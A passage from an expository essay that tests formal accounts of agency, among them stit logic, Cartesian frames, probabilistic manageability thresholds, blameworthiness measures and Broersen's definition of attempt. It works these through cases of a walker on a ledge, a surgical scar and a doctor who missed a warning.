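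A more serious problem for stit and Cartesian frames is that guarantees are rare. Suppose a freak storm could sweep the walker into the sea from either route. However unlikely the storm is, the path no longer guarantees her safety, so she cannot see to it that she does not fall, and her not falling is not ensurable in a Cartesian frame. Garrabrant's example is a meteor that could strike before the agent is born. Every row then contains the meteor world, so no property can have one row entirely inside it and another entirely outside, and the agent controls nothing.

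Garrabrant's remedy is to evaluate the agent's powers assuming there is no meteor. Likewise, assuming there is no storm, the walker can ensure that she does not fall. But someone has to decide which possibilities to set aside. If we also assumed there would be no gust, she could ensure that she stays safe on the ledge.

Another remedy is to accept less than a full guarantee. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends Cartesian frames with *manageability*, under which an agent needs to ensure a property only with a certainty θ about how the other agents behave. If we treat the wind as another agent and set θ at 95%, a walker on the ledge can manage not to fall. At 99% she can't, and we can't tell from the ledge which threshold is right. Another problem is that an agent may be able to manage each of several risks but not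 all of them together. If the walker has a 95% chance of surviving each of ten independent crossings, she can manage each one at the 95% threshold but not the whole series, because her chance of surviving all ten is only about 60%.

If we drop the threshold and count any increase in probability, the test becomes too weak. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner criticise the philosopher Peter Vallentyne for treating an act as the cause of any result it makes more likely. Suppose both of the walker's routes end at the same footbridge, which collapses under her. Taking the ledge raised her chance of a fall, but she would have had this fall on the path too.

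The definition of an attempt in Broersen (2011), *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, has the same weakness. It defines an attempt at a result as the choice that maximises the chance of achieving it. The walker has a 5% chance of falling if she takes the ledge and no chance if she makes her only other choice. If an attempt requires nothing more, she attempts to fall whenever she takes the ledge. If she could also jump, the ledge would no longer maximise the chance of a fall, and the same walk would no longer be an attempt. But whether she is trying to fall can't depend on whether she could have jumped.

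Choosing a result doesn't quite match any of these tests. Stit correctly counts the scar for the patient whose operation was certain to leave one, but the tests of intention don't, because she would want the operation just as much without it. However, stit treats a walker who goes out on the ledge in a gale, with a 99% chance of falling, the same as one who faces a 1% risk, while the blameworthiness measure scores them 0.99 and 0.01.

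Even so, an agent can score high for an outcome he didn't choose. If the warning the doctor didn't read had put the risk of death at 99%, and he could have given a harmless drug instead at no extra cost, he would score 0.99 for a death he never considered. Calculating the score from his own beliefs would bring it closer to a measure of choice, but he would then score 0 and escape blame for not having read the warning.
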